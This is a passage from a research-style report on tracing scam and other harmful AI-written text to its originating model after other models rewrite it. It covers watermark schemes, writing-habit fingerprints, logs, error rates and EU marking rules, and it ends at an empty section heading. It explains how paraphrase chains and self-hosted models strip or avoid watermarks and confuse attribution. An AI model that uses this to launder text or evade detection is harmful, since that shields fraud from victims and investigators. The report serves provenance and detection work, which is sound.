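# Tracing harmful AI output to the model that originated it after other models have rewritten it

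## What rewriting does to evidence of origin

Tracing harmful AI output means identifying the model that produced a piece of text and whoever was using that model. This is hard even when the text hasn't been changed, and harder when other models have paraphrased, translated or summarised it. Such rewriting is now routine because people link language models into pipelines where each model works on the previous one's output. Someone who sees only the final text may be reading words that the model where the harm began never wrote.

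The originator is the model that first produced the harmful content, even if another model produced the final wording. A rewriter is a model that paraphrases, translates, summarises or edits text it receives from another model. Each time a rewriter does this, it adds a hop.

Suppose someone wants to sell shares in a company that does not exist. Model A drafts an investment letter in English. Model B translates it into Portuguese. Model C cuts the translation down to its main points. Agent D, a language model with access to a messaging account, turns the points into chat messages and sends them to several hundred people. One recipient loses her savings and takes her phone to the police, but the messages on it contain only text that D wrote.

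The example is invented, but its parts resemble reported cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Cambodia, that generated and translated messages to the targets of investment, romance and gambling scams. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, one of the services that carried such messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models.

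### Words, content and account

Asking who made the messages on the phone could mean asking which model chose the words, which model supplied the content, or which account ordered the work. D chose the words. A supplied the content, meaning the fake company and the reasons to invest in it. The account is identified by a customer record at a vendor, the company that hosts a model and sees the calls made to it. There may be several such records if the operator, the person or organisation that deploys the agent, bought access to A, B, C and D from different vendors.

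Researchers disagree, sometimes without noticing, about whether authorship of a paraphrased text follows the words or the content. In *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) found two conventions in the literature. Studies of detectors usually assume that the text still belongs to its first author, and count it as a failure when the detector misses that author. Studies that use paraphrasing to produce AI-written text assume that authorship passes to the paraphraser. On one set of news articles, a classifier's score fell from 0.72 to 0.26 after a single ChatGPT paraphrase if the original author counted as the right answer, but only to 0.65 if ChatGPT did. The models date from 2023, but researchers still have to choose between the conventions. Tripto and colleagues think the right choice depends on the task. In a fraud investigation, the content did the damage, so this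 report uses "originator" to mean the model that produced the content.

Commercial watermarks, by contrast, indicate which model chose the words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a translation by Claude carries Claude's mark because Claude chose every word of it. The mark does not distinguish writing from heavy editing, and it contains no information about the user. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that Claude may not be the original author of a marked text. So if B were Claude, an investigator who tested the Portuguese letter could find that Claude chose its wording and wrongly infer that Claude also devised the scheme. The mark also wouldn't identify an account for the investigator to ask about.

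The account is hard to identify for a different reason, which is that the evidence is split. As Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?*, the victim sees the harm but cannot tell which vendor or session lies behind it, while the vendor has logs tied to accounts but no efficient way to find the right session among so many. The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was attributed only when the victim's investigation and OpenAI's came together. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between causal attribution (which agent brought about an outcome) and principal attribution (who authorised the agent's action), and an organisation can manage one and fail at the other.

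### What changes at a hop

Rewriting removes the original wording before it removes the meaning. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links each sentence an agent writes to the passages it drew on. Hou and colleagues tested it on 71 sentences that a model had written in answer to questions about web pages. Similarity by edit distance, which is 1 for identical strings, was about 0.05, while published plagiarism screens look for about 0.51. Matching by meaning worked better. It relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for passages with similar meanings. When Hou and colleagues replaced three quarters of the words in a text at random, word-matching scores fell to 0.26 and the embedding score only to 0.95. The embedding score is robust, but a score that changes so little after so much damage is also a rather blunt measure of whether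 meaning has survived.

With that caution, the content seems to survive rewriting well. In *Chainwash*, Ameen, Islam and colleagues (2026) had small models rewrite 1,605 watermarked texts up to five times in a row. Embedding similarity to the original stayed above 0.92 after one rewrite and around 0.86 after five, while most of the watermark signal disappeared.

Facts in a message, including wrong ones, often survive repeated rewriting. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) wrote briefs containing twelve invented facts each and passed them through six hops in five message formats. A strong model told to relay everything kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format, while a weak model with 1.5 billion parameters kept between 61% and 82%. Zeng also swapped a person's name for a wrong one partway along the weak model's chains, and the wrong name survived to the end in 83 to 100% of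 cases, depending on the format. So if A's letter contains a peculiar mistake, such as an impossible registration number, the mistake may well reach the victim's phone, and an investigator can search for it elsewhere.

But C was told to summarise, unlike Zeng's models, which were told to leave nothing out. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, marked 26 details in a short news article and sent it through chains of 100 relays, asking each model to pass on only the important parts. On average 34% of the details survived, and most of the loss came in the first twenty relays. Names tended to survive, while quotations, hedges and attributions dropped out. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), a study of agents that pass on what they have learned, traces most of the loss to summaries of summaries. In the running example, the company's name would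 probably reach the victim, but a quotation from a made-up analyst probably would not. Losing quotations and attributions makes the investigator's work harder, since they are the details most likely to point back to a source.

Rewriting does not affect the account, because the account never appeared in the text, not even in A's original letter.

### Four kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence might still lead from D's messages back to A or to its user.

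- A watermark is a statistical pattern that a vendor places in a model's word choices with a secret key, and that the key can later detect. To survive a hop it needs enough of those word choices to come through, or else a participating rewriter, one that adds an agreed watermark or provenance record (a stored account of the inputs, models and steps behind an output) as it rewrites.
- A fingerprint consists of the unplanned habits of wording and structure by which a model's text can be recognised, and it survives only if the originator's habits still show beneath the rewriter's.
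- A log is a stored record of model calls. Rewriting cannot damage it, but someone must have kept both the input and the output of the hop, and must be able to match texts whose wording no longer agrees.
- An identifier, such as an agent ID that links an agent or its actions to a deployer, user or model version, survives if every system in the chain passes it along.

Watermarks and fingerprints are part of the text and weaken as models reword it. Logs and identifiers are kept outside the text, so they are easily lost when someone copies it. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *When Only the Final Text Survives* that people copy AI output into emails and reports, which separates it from the records of how it was produced. An auditor may then have only the wording, so the paper proposes giving each agent its own watermark. In the example, the text is separated from its records at the latest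 when D's message reaches the victim's phone.

D's messages are also short. The EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content requires watermarks only in free-form text longer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), according to the law firm Freshfields, and a United Nations University page confirms the exclusion. A vendor could therefore follow the code and leave all of D's messages unmarked. Fingerprinting and internal logging are optional under the code.

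### Who runs the models

How much of this evidence an investigator can obtain depends on who runs the pipeline.

If one company runs the whole chain, it can log A's draft, both rewrites and D's messages, and it knows which employee or customer started the job. It still has to find the step that went wrong. Reid and colleagues describe three ways this can fail: the records have gaps, the records are complete but the decisive step is hard to pick out, or there is no decisive step because the harm grew out of many individually reasonable ones. They think better record-keeping can address the first two. Harm with no decisive step is attributable only to the participating agents together.

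Different companies may run the models. If model A writes a letter in English and model B translates it, A's vendor has a record of the English letter and the account that requested it. B's vendor has a record of a translation job, perhaps under a different account and name. Both records can be accurate even though neither company has a record of the whole sequence. To establish that B translated the letter A wrote, the vendors would have to compare records, and they would need a reason to do so.

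Some of the models may instead be self-hosted, meaning the operator has downloaded a model's open weights (its published parameters) and runs it on private machines. No vendor sees those calls, and the operator controls the software that would insert a watermark. If B is self-hosted, the vendors of A and C may both have good logs, but neither will have a record of what B did, so investigators have to connect the two logs using whatever evidence of origin remains in the text.

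Chocron and colleagues exclude fully self-hosted agents from their scope, arguing that even malicious operators tend to rent hosted models because those are the most capable. They cite an espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets. The argument is persuasive for planning and tool use but weaker for translation and summary, which need less capable models. Even so, a large Chinese influence operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) appears to have included locally deployed models among its tools.

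### Routine and deliberate rewriting

Most rewriting serves an ordinary purpose, such as translating a letter so that someone else can read it, rather than concealment. Agent software also rewrites text through context compaction, which shortens a session's history as it approaches the limit of what the model can take in. This can remove information unintentionally. Hou and colleagues cite a publicly reported incident in which an assistant with access to a mailbox deleted business emails after compaction had removed the instruction not to delete them, and nobody had an objective way to tell what else had been lost. Even in fraud, much of the rewriting is routine office work. In one of OpenAI's 2026 cases, scammers used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff.

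Other rewriting is meant to conceal a source. Ameen and colleagues model a user who runs a watermarked text through other models so that the detector no longer flags it, while keeping its meaning intact. A paraphrase made for concealment can be identical to one made for readability, so an investigator cannot determine the purpose from the text alone.

Operators differ in how far they will cooperate with tracing. An honest operator can keep logs, pass identifiers along and choose participating rewriters, and most tracing proposals work much better with that help. For this reason, Chocron and colleagues design two versions of their canary, one for operators who are not evading and one for those who are. The canary is distinctive content placed where an agent will read it, so that the vendor can later find it in its logs. Results from routine rewriting may not hold when an operator is trying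 to evade tracing.

### Counting the errors

Even if some signal survives rewriting, a detector can miss texts that carry it and flag texts that do not. The true-positive rate is the share of texts with the signal that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of texts without the signal that it flags.

Before any rewriting, the detector in *Chainwash* flagged 87.9% of the 1,605 watermarked texts. At the threshold used, it has a roughly 5% chance of flagging a text with no watermark. If a messaging company ran such a detector on 10,000 messages, 100 of them watermarked, it would correctly flag about 88 and wrongly flag about 495. Only 15% of the flags would be correct, so a company that closed an account for each flag would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong. A stricter threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would reduce the false flags to about ten,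 but the detector would also miss more of the watermarked messages.

Rewriting lowers the true-positive rate without reducing false alarms, so a smaller share of flags is correct. If the detector caught only 20 of the 100 marked messages after a translation, it would still raise the 495 false flags, and about 4% of all flags would be correct.

A watermark test checks for one key at a time, while fingerprinting usually means choosing among several models. Closed-set attribution assumes the true source is among them. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, trained a classifier to identify which of eight models from different families had written a response. Using their combined set of features, it was right 81% of the time on unaltered text, compared with 12.5% for guessing. But if A were a ninth model, the classifier would still have to pick one of the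 eight and would always be wrong. Open-set attribution also allows the answer "none of these".

Modarres and colleagues observe that most earlier work on attribution is closed-set. They also cite benchmarks in which detectors of AI-written text did worse on text from unseen models, which is discouraging for open-set attribution but only indirect evidence. A closed-set test is adequate for a company that runs its whole pipeline, because the company can list every candidate model. The police officer holding the victim's phone has no such list, and anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model adds another candidate.

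## The case for watermarking text as it is generated

Supporters of watermarking expect most investigators to have the text but no logs, like the police officer in the running example. They conclude that the text itself should contain the evidence of its origin. Nian and colleagues hold an ambitious version of this view, in which the final text also records which agent wrote each part.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind's account of its own watermark, criticises two other ways to test text of unknown origin. A vendor could store everything its model writes and search for matches, but this would mean keeping all its users' conversations. It could also train a classifier to recognise AI writing, but classifiers do badly on kinds of text they were not built for and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more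 often than others. They also depend on a difference between human and machine writing that may shrink as models improve. With a watermark, the vendor creates the difference deliberately and can calculate how often unmarked text would show the same pattern by chance.

The drawback is that watermarking helps only with text from a model whose vendor had switched it on before the harm occurred.

### The red-green watermark

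The easiest scheme to follow is the red-green watermark, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, a raw score known as a logit. It converts the logits into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them. The watermarking software steps in just before the draw:

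1. It puts the previous token and a secret key through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, containing a share γ (gamma) of all tokens, and a red list containing the rest.
3. It adds a constant δ (delta) to the logit of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities, and the software starts again with new lists.

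Setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², or about 7.4. If the model would otherwise be equally likely to pick "overcast", which is green, or "grey", which is red, it will now pick "overcast" 88% of the time. In the next sentence the lists will be different, and "grey" may be the green one.

The push toward green tokens hardly matters when one token is almost certain. After "Barack", a model might give "Obama" a probability of 99.9%. Even if "Obama" is red and every alternative is green, its probability falls only to about 99.3%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a cruder version that bans red tokens, which would prevent the model from writing "Obama" whenever it was red.

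To test a text, someone with the key rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. This takes no access to the model, and it works on a fragment of a longer text. A writer who knew nothing of the lists would hit a green token with probability γ each time. Among T tokens one therefore expects γT green ones, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). If the actual count is G, the test statistic is

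z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

or the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the expected one.

Suppose investigators recover model A's original 300-token English letter, before any translation. With γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of that length would contain 75 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √56.25 = 7.5. The investigators find a green share of 0.374, or about 112 tokens, so z = (112.2 − 75) / 7.5, or about 5. No reader would notice that 37% of the tokens were green instead of 25%, but an excess this large would occur by chance in roughly one unmarked text in a million.

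Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, which happens for about three in 100,000 unmarked texts. At that threshold, the messaging company described earlier would expect less than one false flag among its 9,900 unmarked messages, instead of 495.

Short texts are hard to test because z grows only with the square root of the number of tokens. At the same green share, 200 tokens give a z of about 4.05, just over the detection threshold, and a 50-token chat message gives about 2, which unmarked text reaches about 2% of the time. An investigator with hundreds of agent D's messages could pool them. Pooling would help less if D sent nearly the same text to everyone, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting a repeated sequence of tokens only once. Otherwise a stock phrase that happened to be green would raise the score every time it appeared, and unmarked text might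 be flagged.

"A Watermark for Large Language Models" tests its method by having OPT-1.3B, a small open model, continue news articles for 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The detector flagged 98.4% of about 500 marked texts. Most of the misses were texts in which the model had few plausible next words, typically because it was reproducing memorised text.

Spike entropy measures how much choice a model had. For next-token probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is the sum of pₖ / (1 + c·pₖ), where c is a constant that depends on γ and δ. It is lowest when a single token has all the probability. If S is the average spike entropy over a text of T tokens and α = e^δ, the expected number of green tokens is at least γαTS / (1 + (α − 1)γ). In the news test, S averaged 0.807, which gives at least 142 green tokens out of 200. The actual average was 159.5, well above the roughly 128 needed to flag the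 text.

The mark is spread over the whole text, so it can withstand some editing. Changing one token affects only the test at that position and the next. For the version that bans red tokens, Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that changing 200 tokens of a 1,000-token text in the most damaging way would still leave z at about 6.3, but translation replaces all the tokens.

### SynthID-Text

Adding δ makes some words more likely than the model would, which a company selling the model's writing may not want. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text can leave the probabilities unchanged and change only the source of the randomness. Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID-Text, traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by computer scientist Scott Aaronson and compares them to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are effectively random, but someone who knows pi can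 check afterwards whether they came from its digits.

At each step, the software hashes the last four tokens together with the key to produce a seed. The seed determines a set of scoring functions (g₁, g₂ and so on), each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. The software then draws several candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities and runs a knockout tournament. With three functions, it draws eight candidates. It pairs them and keeps the one in each pair with the higher g₁ score, choosing at random if the scores are equal. It repeats this with g₂ for the remaining four and g₃ for the last two, and the model outputs the winner.

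A one-round tournament shows why watermarking preserves the model's word probabilities. Suppose the model is evenly split between "overcast" and "grey", and the software draws two candidates. Half the time it draws the same word twice, and otherwise the higher-scoring word wins. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, "overcast" wins 75% of the time overall. With the scores reversed, it wins 25% of the time. Both cases are equally common across seeds, so the model still uses each word half the time. But the winning word's score averages 0.625 across all seeds, including those that give both words the same score, while a word chosen without the key would average 0.5. The detector measures that excess, averaged over every token and every round.

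If the model were certain of the next word, both candidates would be the same and the average would stay at 0.5, so SynthID-Text also works less well on predictable text. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can have the same effect. The signal in each word may therefore weaken as models improve.

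They usually ran 30 rounds, which gives more evidence per token than three rounds would. On several open models, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than the best competing method that preserves quality. A stronger setting, which alters the probabilities, was also easier to detect than the red-green watermark for the same loss of quality. Detection worked about equally well across languages, which would matter for a letter in Portuguese.

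Google tested whether users would notice a watermark by sending a random share of Gemini chatbot queries to a watermarked model and comparing nearly 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Raters also saw no difference when they compared a smaller model's watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions.

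Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) note in *Watermarks Without Verification* that Google ran the live test itself and reported only totals. They tested the open-source version on two open-weight models, and their results for prose were consistent with Google's. The watermark made no more difference than changing the random seed. On code, it lowered one model's correctness by three points, and the detector did little better than chance. Code has to be exact, so there are few free choices that can carry a watermark. This kind of watermark would therefore help an investigator much less in tracing a malicious program than in tracing a letter.

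### A separate key for each agent

A vendor's watermark can show that the vendor's model was involved, but it can't show which agent wrote the text if all four agents in a pipeline run on that model. Nian and colleagues' method, Implicit Execution Tracing, gives each agent its own key.

While an agent writes, the software nudges the logits in a pattern that depends on the agent's key and the preceding text. The detector later scores each token of the finished text under every agent's key. Scores for single tokens are noisy, so the detector averages them over a 64-token window that moves forward 16 tokens at a time. In each window, it measures the top-scoring agent's lead over the runner-up. This lead changes where one agent stops writing and another begins. A change-point test, which adds up deviations from the average lead, looks for the most likely points where the writer changed. The detector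 then assigns each stretch between these points to the agent that scores highest on it.

Nian and colleagues tested this with groups of four, five and six agents, all running on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model. The agents worked in a chain, a star or a tree, with 100 samples for each combination of layout and group size. On average, the detector assigned between 94.2 and 95.7% of tokens to the right agent.

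ChatGPT and DeepSeek models, which divided up the same text without keys, scored 19 to 32%, not far above guessing. Comparing the method with these chatbots overstates its advantage, because simpler tools did much better than they did. A word-frequency classifier trained on each agent's opening response reached 80 to 84%, and matching by vocabulary reached 90 to 93% when Nian and colleagues supplied the true boundaries between agents. So the keys add roughly 11 to 14 percentage points over an ordinary classifier, although the classifier needs labelled samples of each agent's writing, which an investigator may not have.

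They also tried the method on failure attribution, which means finding the agent whose mistake made a whole task fail. They used Who&When, a set of transcripts labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. A judge model read each transcript in one of three ways, and the table shows how often it named the right agent.

| How the judge read the transcript | Names kept, no keys | Names removed, no keys | Names removed, with keys |
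|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3% | 5.2% | 26.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 0% | 23.8% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 0% | 22.2% |

The keys restored between half and two thirds of the accuracy the judge had with the names in place. The near-zero scores exaggerate the gain a little, since the experiment gave every agent the same generic label and then asked the judge which one was at fault. The keys hardly helped the judge find the step where things went wrong. Accuracy rose from 10.3 to 15.2% when the judge went step by step, and fell slightly with the other two methods.

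Nian and colleagues also damaged the transcripts by joining all the turns into one stream and cutting it at random points. The keys then helped two of the methods name the agent but lowered the step-by-step method's accuracy from 36.0% to 27.0%. In the other tracing experiments, they replaced names, email addresses and similar details with placeholders, and accuracy barely changed.

All of this damage leaves nearly every word unchanged. No experiment, in the main text or the appendix, passes the text through a model that lacks the keys. The accuracy of 94 to 96% therefore applies to text in which the agents' contributions appear side by side, as in a report with several authors. In the running example, each model replaced the wording it received, so a company that gave A, B, C and D separate keys would mostly find D's key in the final text.

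### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

Until 2026, vendors could decide whether to watermark text. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect it as AI-generated. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, sets out one way to comply. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission.

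Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to convince national authorities that their own measures are adequate. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. Nemecek and colleagues report that they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Microsoft.

The drafters agree with the supporters of watermarking about plain text. Images, PDFs and Word files generally need both signed metadata and a watermark. Text pasted into a chat window cannot carry metadata, so the Code relies on the watermark alone for such text. The drafters concede that a watermark may be less reliable on passages just over the 200-token minimum.

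The Code's section on robustness requires signatories to make their marks robust to "typical processing operations", such as word substitution, paraphrasing and translation cycles, and to assess how well the marks resist deliberate removal and tampering. These duties apply only as far as is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art. The Code sets no minimum detection rate, and companies test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. A vendor whose mark disappears in translation could probably still comply if no available mark does better.

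In *Watermarking*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) hold that no strong watermark can withstand an attacker who adapts to it. They propose a form of compliance that regulators can audit without anyone promising universal robustness: a certificate before a system goes on the market, signed detector reports, and recalibration once the system is in use.

The Code does less for text that passes between companies. Signatories promise their best efforts to preserve marks on content that users feed into their systems, but only marks in metadata. The Code does not require any vendor to run a participating rewriter. If A's vendor watermarks the English letter and B's vendor translates it, B's vendor has to add its own watermark but does not have to look for A's or carry it over into the Portuguese.

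Vendors may restrict their text detectors to verified experts because the results can mislead, but they must give law enforcement free access. On request, the detector must issue a signed result with a timestamp and a hash of the text, which would let an investigator later prove which text the result refers to. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors interoperable, which would spare investigators from trying one vendor after another. They could use a common query format, a public signal in the text that indicates which detector to use, or a shared detection service.

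### Watermarks in use at the end of 2026

Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, at first only for new Claude models, and has since extended it to older ones. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) records that Anthropic's support page listed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 as unmarked in September and as marked by 8 November. In early December Anthropic listed nineteen models with text watermarks, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, although six of the older ones may not carry the mark reliably in some configurations. The mark also covers nearly all of these models when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. An investigator needs to know when a text was written as well as which model wrote it, because a scam letter that Haiku 4.5 wrote in early September would probably contain no mark.

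Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can request access, as can some business customers that must check their own output. The victim in the example could not test the messages on her phone, but the police officer could request access to test them.

A positive result would not directly identify a customer, because Claude's watermark contains no information about the user, and Anthropic says the key doesn't either. Some users suspected otherwise when the company announced the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a vendor could identify customers without adding anything to the text, by giving each customer a separate key and checking which one matches. Nobody outside the company could distinguish this from a single shared key, so only an audit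 of how Anthropic manages its keys could show whether it uses separate ones.

Customer keys could help trace fraud by linking a text directly to an account, but they would also make every customer's writing traceable, including that of journalists and dissidents. They would also require longer texts. Testing one unmarked text against a million keys at z > 4 would produce about 30 false matches. To keep the chance of any false match near 1%, the vendor would have to raise the threshold to about 5.6. At the green share in the worked example, reaching that threshold takes about 380 tokens instead of 200.

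Outsiders also know little about how well the deployed watermarks work. Desyatirikov tried to determine whether a Claude model's output carries a watermark, without access to the key or the detector. The result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance, although follow-up tests on other Claude models made a watermark the more likely explanation for the audit's findings. Nemecek and colleagues report that no vendor has published the calibration of its deployed detector, so an investigator who gets a positive result has no public error rate to judge it by.

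Google has watermarked Gemini's text with SynthID-Text since 2024. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reports that major vendors introduced text watermarks and signed metadata in August, but in September Nemecek and colleagues still counted SynthID-Text as the only text watermark in use at consumer scale. A company that signs the Code commits to marking its text, but outsiders can't learn from the signature which scheme the company uses or how strong the mark is.

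OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it. It argued that people could get around the mark too easily, that even a low false-positive rate would produce many wrong accusations at its scale, and that the watermark would burden non-native speakers more because they rely more on AI for help with writing. A stricter detection threshold would reduce false accusations, but it would not help non-native speakers whose text carries a mark because a model did polish it. OpenAI has since signed the Code, and the grace period for its older systems ended on 2 December.

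Open-weight models remain the largest gap in watermarking. Since 2024, any developer has been able to add SynthID-Text to such a model with free software from Google DeepMind, as Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* describes. But the operator of a self-hosted model can leave the watermark off, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement is difficult.

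## The case for recognising a model by its writing habits

Supporters of fingerprinting point out that a self-hosted model without a watermark still has the writing habits it acquired in training. An investigator can learn those habits from samples, which anyone with access to the model can generate by prompting it. The model's maker doesn't have to hold a key, run a detector or answer a request. The method also works on old text, as long as the model can still be sampled.

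A computer can easily detect these habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each of five chat models. It identified the source of 97.1% of new responses, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o tended to use "such as", "certainly" and "overall", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to use "according to" and "based on". Accuracy fell only to 88.9% when the punctuation was removed and the words of every response were shuffled, so much of what identifies a model is which words it uses and how often.

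Fingerprints may also help with program code, where SynthID-Text barely works. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a classifier that distinguished GPT-4.1's code from GPT-4o's with more than 97% accuracy.

A match identifies the model but not the account that used it. If the model is available only from its maker, the investigator learns which vendor to ask for records. Thousands of people may have copies of an open-weight model, and there may be no vendor to ask. A match is therefore least useful for open-weight models, which is also where fingerprinting has its clearest advantage over watermarking.

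### How a classifier learns a model's habits

Modarres and colleagues, whose eight-model test came up earlier, gave the same 799 prompts to one model each from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT families. They then turned every response into numbers, using four families of features:

- Structural features describe how a response is laid out. There are 25 of them, including counts of sentences, paragraphs, headings, list items and commas.
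- Stylistic features cover the variety of the vocabulary, the length of words, the share of pronouns and other function words, and the order of parts of speech.
- Lexical features record the words themselves, pairs of neighbouring words, and runs of three to five characters. A term gets more weight if it is common in one response but rare in the others.
- Embedding features are 1,536 numbers from an OpenAI embedding model, which pick up some wording and style as well as meaning.

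The main classifier is a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each feature and each model. For a new text, it multiplies every feature by its weight for model k and adds up the results to get a score sₖ. It then converts the eight scores into probabilities,

P(k) = e^(sₖ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s₈)),

and picks the model with the highest one. Modarres and colleagues trained it on four fifths of the prompts and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every prompt had been in the test set. All responses to a prompt stayed on the same side of the split, so the classifier could not do well by remembering how a particular model had answered a particular question.

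### Accuracy after rewriting

To test how much of a model's fingerprint remains after another model rewrites its text, Modarres and colleagues had GPT-4o mini reword each response thoroughly while keeping its facts and approximate length. They also made versions without surface cues such as formatting, punctuation and capital letters. The table shows the percentage of responses for which the classifier chose the right model out of eight.

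| Features | Original text | Surface cues removed | Paraphrased | Paraphrased, surface cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 52.4 | 25.6 | 48.1 | 23.1 |
| Stylistic | 60.7 | 49.6 | 53.3 | 41.8 |
| Lexical | 80.1 | 67.8 | 68.2 | 53.9 |
| Embedding | 66.0 | 50.9 | 57.8 | 41.9 |
| All combined | 81.4 | 67.0 | 71.9 | 55.9 |

Paraphrasing hardly affects the structural features, probably because the rewriter was told to keep the original's paragraphs and lists. It affects the lexical features more, though a classifier using them still does far better than guessing. The last column is the closest to the running example, since a chat message rarely keeps a letter's headings and layout. An accuracy of 55.9% is more than four times what guessing would achieve, but the classifier still picks the wrong model 44% of the time. That may be enough to decide which vendor to approach first, but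 Modarres and colleagues warn against using attribution as the only basis for decisions about individuals.

Sun and colleagues' five-model classifier was right 91.4% of the time after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after summarisation into a single paragraph. If these results carry over to the running example, model C's summary would weaken A's fingerprint far more than B's translation would. The translation result also suggests that the fingerprint lies partly in content, such as how much detail a model gives, because a Chinese translation keeps none of the English words.

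However, the classifiers in these tests had probably all learned from the same rewriter's text. Sun and colleagues state that they trained theirs on rewritten responses. Modarres and colleagues don't say so, but they recomputed the features for every version of the text and fitted the vocabulary on the training portion each time, which implies that the classifier they tested on paraphrases had also learned from paraphrases. GPT-4o mini is the only rewriter either study names.

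The results therefore show what an investigator can recover when the rewriter is known. A company that runs its whole pipeline could take samples from each candidate originator, pass them through its own models B and C, and train a classifier on the output. But the police officer with the victim's phone doesn't know which models served as B and C. If any of eight models could have filled each of the three roles, there are 512 possible chains, and imitating each one would require separate training samples.

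The officer could instead train a classifier on unaltered text, but the sharp drop that Tripto and colleagues found after a single ChatGPT paraphrase suggests that it might not work on rewritten text. The rewriter's own habits could also produce a false match. Training on text from many rewriters might help with an unfamiliar one, but neither Modarres and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report testing this.

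### Related models

Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Modarres and colleagues tested them in pairs, so guessing would be right half the time. With the combined features, the classifier distinguished Claude Haiku 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4 in 83% of cases and GPT-4.1 from GPT-4.1 mini in 79%. For the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, the figure was only 61%, falling to 55% after paraphrasing and the removal of surface cues. Confusing two Claude models may not matter much to an investigator, who would usually approach the same vendor.

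A more serious problem is that models can inherit habits from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher, often on text the teacher generated. The student still has some habits of its own. Modarres and colleagues' classifier could tell student from teacher about 75% of the time for a Llama pair, 78% for a Gemma pair and over 99% for a Mistral pair. After paraphrasing the text and removing surface cues, the figures were 66%, 63% and 83%.

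But those tests included both models as candidates. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six distilled models with known teachers and offered only GPT, Claude and Gemini as possible answers. For every distilled model, the most common answer was its teacher's family, which made up between 63.3% and 93.6% of the answers. Sun and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a Llama and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Their classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart dropped from 96.5% to 59.8%.

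If a scam letter matches Claude's writing habits, it could have come from a different model that someone trained on Claude's output. Anthropic would then have no record of the letter, however good its logs were.

Light fine-tuning changes a fingerprint less. Modarres and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems using LoRA, a method that adds a small update to a model's weights, and varied the strength of the update. Using lexical features, the classifier distinguished the adapted models from the originals 60% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen. A classifier trained only on the original's output might therefore still recognise a lightly modified copy, although Modarres and colleagues did not test this directly.

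### Short texts and constrained tasks

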